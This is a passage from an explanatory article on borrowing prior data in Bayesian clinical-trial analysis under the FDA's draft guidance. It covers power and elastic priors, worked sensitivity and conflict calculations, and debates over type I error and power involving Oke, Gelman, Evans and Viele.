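The final trial succeeded only because its analysis borrowed data from the earlier one. In the final trial alone, the success rates were about 71% and 62%, and a flat prior would give a probability of only about 92% that REBYOTA was better. The case for borrowing was fairly strong, because both trials were randomized and tested the same product for the same purpose. However, Khanna and colleagues adjusted the data to make the two trials more comparable before calculating the published estimates. The original estimates were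 70.4% and 58.1%, so the adjustment raised the difference only slightly, from 12.3 to 13.1 percentage points, but the FDA now warns that reanalysing completed studies can introduce bias by fitting the analysis to chance results.

Earlier results can mislead even when handled carefully. Companies usually run a large trial because a smaller one went well, and part of that success may have been luck. Patients and standard treatments also change over time. The FDA therefore expects companies to discount old data in many cases. The simplest method, the power prior, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, each earlier patient counts half as much as a new one.

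A power prior with a fixed power borrows the same amount from an earlier trial whatever the new trial finds. Other methods, including mixture priors, borrow less if the new results disagree with the old. An elastic prior, for example, uses a chosen function to convert the degree of agreement into a degree of borrowing. These methods protect better against a misleading earlier trial, but someone has to decide how quickly borrowing should decrease as disagreement grows. The FDA acknowledges that the elastic prior's flexibility may make any particular choice harder to justify.

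### A small sensitivity analysis

Suppose the painkiller trial runs to the end and finds a benefit of 2.5 points, with a standard error of 2. An earlier trial of the same size found a benefit of 5 points, also with a standard error of 2. If each earlier patient counts as a fraction w of a new one, the formula for a normal mean gives a posterior with

mean (2.5 + 5w)/(1 + w) and standard deviation 2/√(1 + w)

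The table gives the results for several values of w and for a skeptic who ignores the earlier trial. Her prior is centred on zero and carries as much information as 200 patients.

| Prior | Estimated benefit | Probability of any benefit | Probability of more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial ignored (w = 0) | 2.5 points | 89% | 60% |
| Earlier patients count as a quarter | 3.0 points | 95% | 71% |
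| Earlier patients count as a half | 3.3 points | 98% | 79% |
| Earlier patients count in full | 3.8 points | 99.6% | 89% |
| Skeptic | 1.3 points | 81% | 30% |

If the trial needs a probability of 97.5% to succeed, the painkiller passes when w is at least 0.44 and fails otherwise. A company that had planned to use 0.5 could report success, but a reviewer who thinks 0.4 is just as reasonable would be right to say the trial had failed. Reporting the value of w at which the conclusion changes is more informative than giving one or two alternative analyses, because readers can compare that value with their own view of how relevant the earlier trial is.

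The right value of w depends on medical questions outside the calculation, such as whether the two trials enrolled similar patients and used the same dose. The calculation does show that the painkiller probably has some effect, but whether the benefit exceeds 2 points is much less certain.

For complicated models, statisticians can similarly vary the strength of the prior. A program called priorsense does this after the model has been fitted. It raises the prior or the likelihood to different powers and measures how much the posterior changes.

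### When the earlier trial and the new one conflict

The FDA also wants companies to plan for data that are surprising under the prior. Box's check compares the observed data with what the prior predicted. For the painkiller, the earlier trial at full strength predicts that the new one will find a benefit of about 5 points, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8. The actual result of 2.5 is 0.9 standard deviations below the prediction, so there is no sign of conflict.

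This is weak reassurance, however. The new result would differ from the prediction at the usual 5% level only if it fell below −0.5 points, which would mean that patients on the painkiller did worse than those on the placebo. Estimates from two small trials can differ considerably without the difference being statistically significant.

The FDA asks companies to simulate the trial in advance for a wide range of true effects, including no effect, to see how much harm a misleading prior could do. *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"* recommends using a model that allows for conflict between the prior and the data, for example by including a parameter for how much trials differ or by using a prior with heavier tails, which would have helped the doctor whose patients averaged 180.

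### Should priors come only from published data?

In *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, Oke (2026) responds to the FDA's support for Bayesian methods in trials by warning that biases in the prior carry over into the results. As safeguards, he wants informative priors to come from published empirical research rather than individual experts' opinions, and he wants a reference analysis without any informative prior. He also thinks Bayesian results should supplement conventional ones, not replace them.

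He recommends translating a prior into data that could be added to the study. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a drug changes the risk of a rare side effect by no more than a factor of 4 in either direction. A normal prior on the logarithm of the relative risk then has a variance of ½. In a large trial with equal groups and A cases in each, the log relative risk has a variance of about 2/A, so her prior is equivalent to a trial with 4 cases in each group. If she narrows the range to a factor of 2, it is equivalent to 16 cases in each. Readers can question this much more easily than a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, because they can ask what evidence supports those 32 cases and whether it is as good as the trial's own.

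Published research can also produce a bad prior. Journals tend to favor statistically significant results, and a small study usually has to overestimate an effect to get one. For instance, if the true effect equals one standard error, the estimates that are significantly positive average about 2.5 times the truth. A prior centered on such estimates would be badly wrong. It is therefore essential, as Oke further demands, that people examine the source of a prior as critically as the study's own data.

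Scott Evans and three other statisticians with long experience of clinical trials wrote a separate critique of the FDA's draft, which Gelman answers in his blog post. They worry that Bayesian methods give up some of the benefits of randomization, let companies insert their own opinions, and depend on assumptions that nobody can check. Gelman thinks the first point is wrong, because a Bayesian analysis of a randomized trial relies on the randomization in its likelihood. He accepts that a bad prior can give a bad posterior, and agrees with the critics that results from an informative prior should appear next to results without one.

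A reader called Ben asked why a regulator would let a drug company choose the prior at all, calling this a conflict of interest. Gelman answered that companies already choose the statistical model and the effect size they assume when planning how many patients to enrol. The comparison is not quite fair, because an optimistic prior counts as evidence after the trial, while an optimistic effect size only makes the trial smaller.

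In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek propose that the analyst should state the prior clearly and that readers should be able to assess its influence on the result. They also note that regulators already use judgement informally. They cite a survey of 912 FDA applications in which the agency approved some drugs after a further review, having reinterpreted existing evidence without any new evidence. A written prior would at least make that judgement visible.

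### Can borrowing raise a trial's power?

A trial's power is the probability that it succeeds if the drug works. Companies hope that borrowing will raise power, but several recent papers argue that it can't if the type I error rate must stay capped at the usual level.

For the painkiller, an ordinary trial with a 2.5% type I error rate succeeds when the observed benefit exceeds 3.9 points. If the drug's true effect is 5 points, the trial's power is 71%. Counting each earlier patient as half a new one lowers the threshold to 2.3 points and raises the power to 91%, but a useless drug would then pass 12.5% of the time. To bring that rate back to 2.5%, the regulator would have to raise the required posterior probability from 97.5% to 99.6%, which would return the threshold to 3.9 points and the power to 71%.

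The FDA does not recommend using the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows from earlier evidence. The agency considers it inconsistent to build a prior on evidence that the drug works and then judge the prior by assuming that it doesn't. Gelman and colleagues agree that the rate loses its meaning when there is substantial prior information. But trials are run partly because promising early evidence is sometimes wrong, so regulators have good reason to ask what would happen in that case. An error rate of 12.5% means that a trial of an ineffective drug would wrongly find that it works 12.5% of the time, though it doesn't measure how likely the drug is to be ineffective.

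In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* (November 2026), Viele considers trials that borrow historical data only for the control group, the patients who don't receive the new drug. He accepts that limiting false positives is important but questions whether the limit has to hold in every possible situation. Viele writes for Berry Consultants, which designs trials of this kind, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

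The effect of borrowing controls depends on how well the past patients match the current ones. Suppose the painkiller trial has 100 patients in each group and also uses the average relief of 100 past placebo patients, at full weight. The trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a benefit is above 97.5%. The table assumes that the drug's true benefit, if it has one, is 5 points.

| True average relief on placebo now, compared with the past patients' average | Type I error rate | Power |
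|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 2.5% | 71% |
| 2 points lower | 0.3% | 65% |
| The same | 1.6% | 85% |
| 2 points higher | 6.5% | 95% |

If past and current patients would do equally well on a placebo on average, borrowing both reduces false positives and increases power. If current patients would do better than past ones on a placebo, borrowing makes the drug look more effective than it is, and the type I error rate exceeds 2.5% once the difference is more than 0.6 points. A rule that caps the rate at 2.5% for every possible difference therefore rules out this kind of borrowing. But if past and current patients come from the same population and differ only by chance, the average type I error rate is exactly 2.5% and the average power is 82%.

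Viele compares this to choosing an operation for patients who belong to one of two subtypes that doctors can't tell apart. One operation kills 2.5% of patients of either subtype. Another kills 1.0% of the first subtype and 2.6% of the second. Capping the death rate at 2.5% for each subtype rules out the second operation, even though it causes fewer deaths overall if fewer than about 94% of the patients belong to the second subtype.

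The mathematical result and Viele's argument are compatible because they concern different caps on the type I error rate. Borrowing can increase power if the cap applies to the average rate across possible differences, but not if it applies to every possible difference. Calculating that average requires another prior, because somebody has to judge how probable each difference is. The stricter cap avoids that judgement and protects against a company that picks past patients who did unusually badly. A regulator who accepts a cap on the average has to guard against this in another way, such as checking which past studies the company left out and why.
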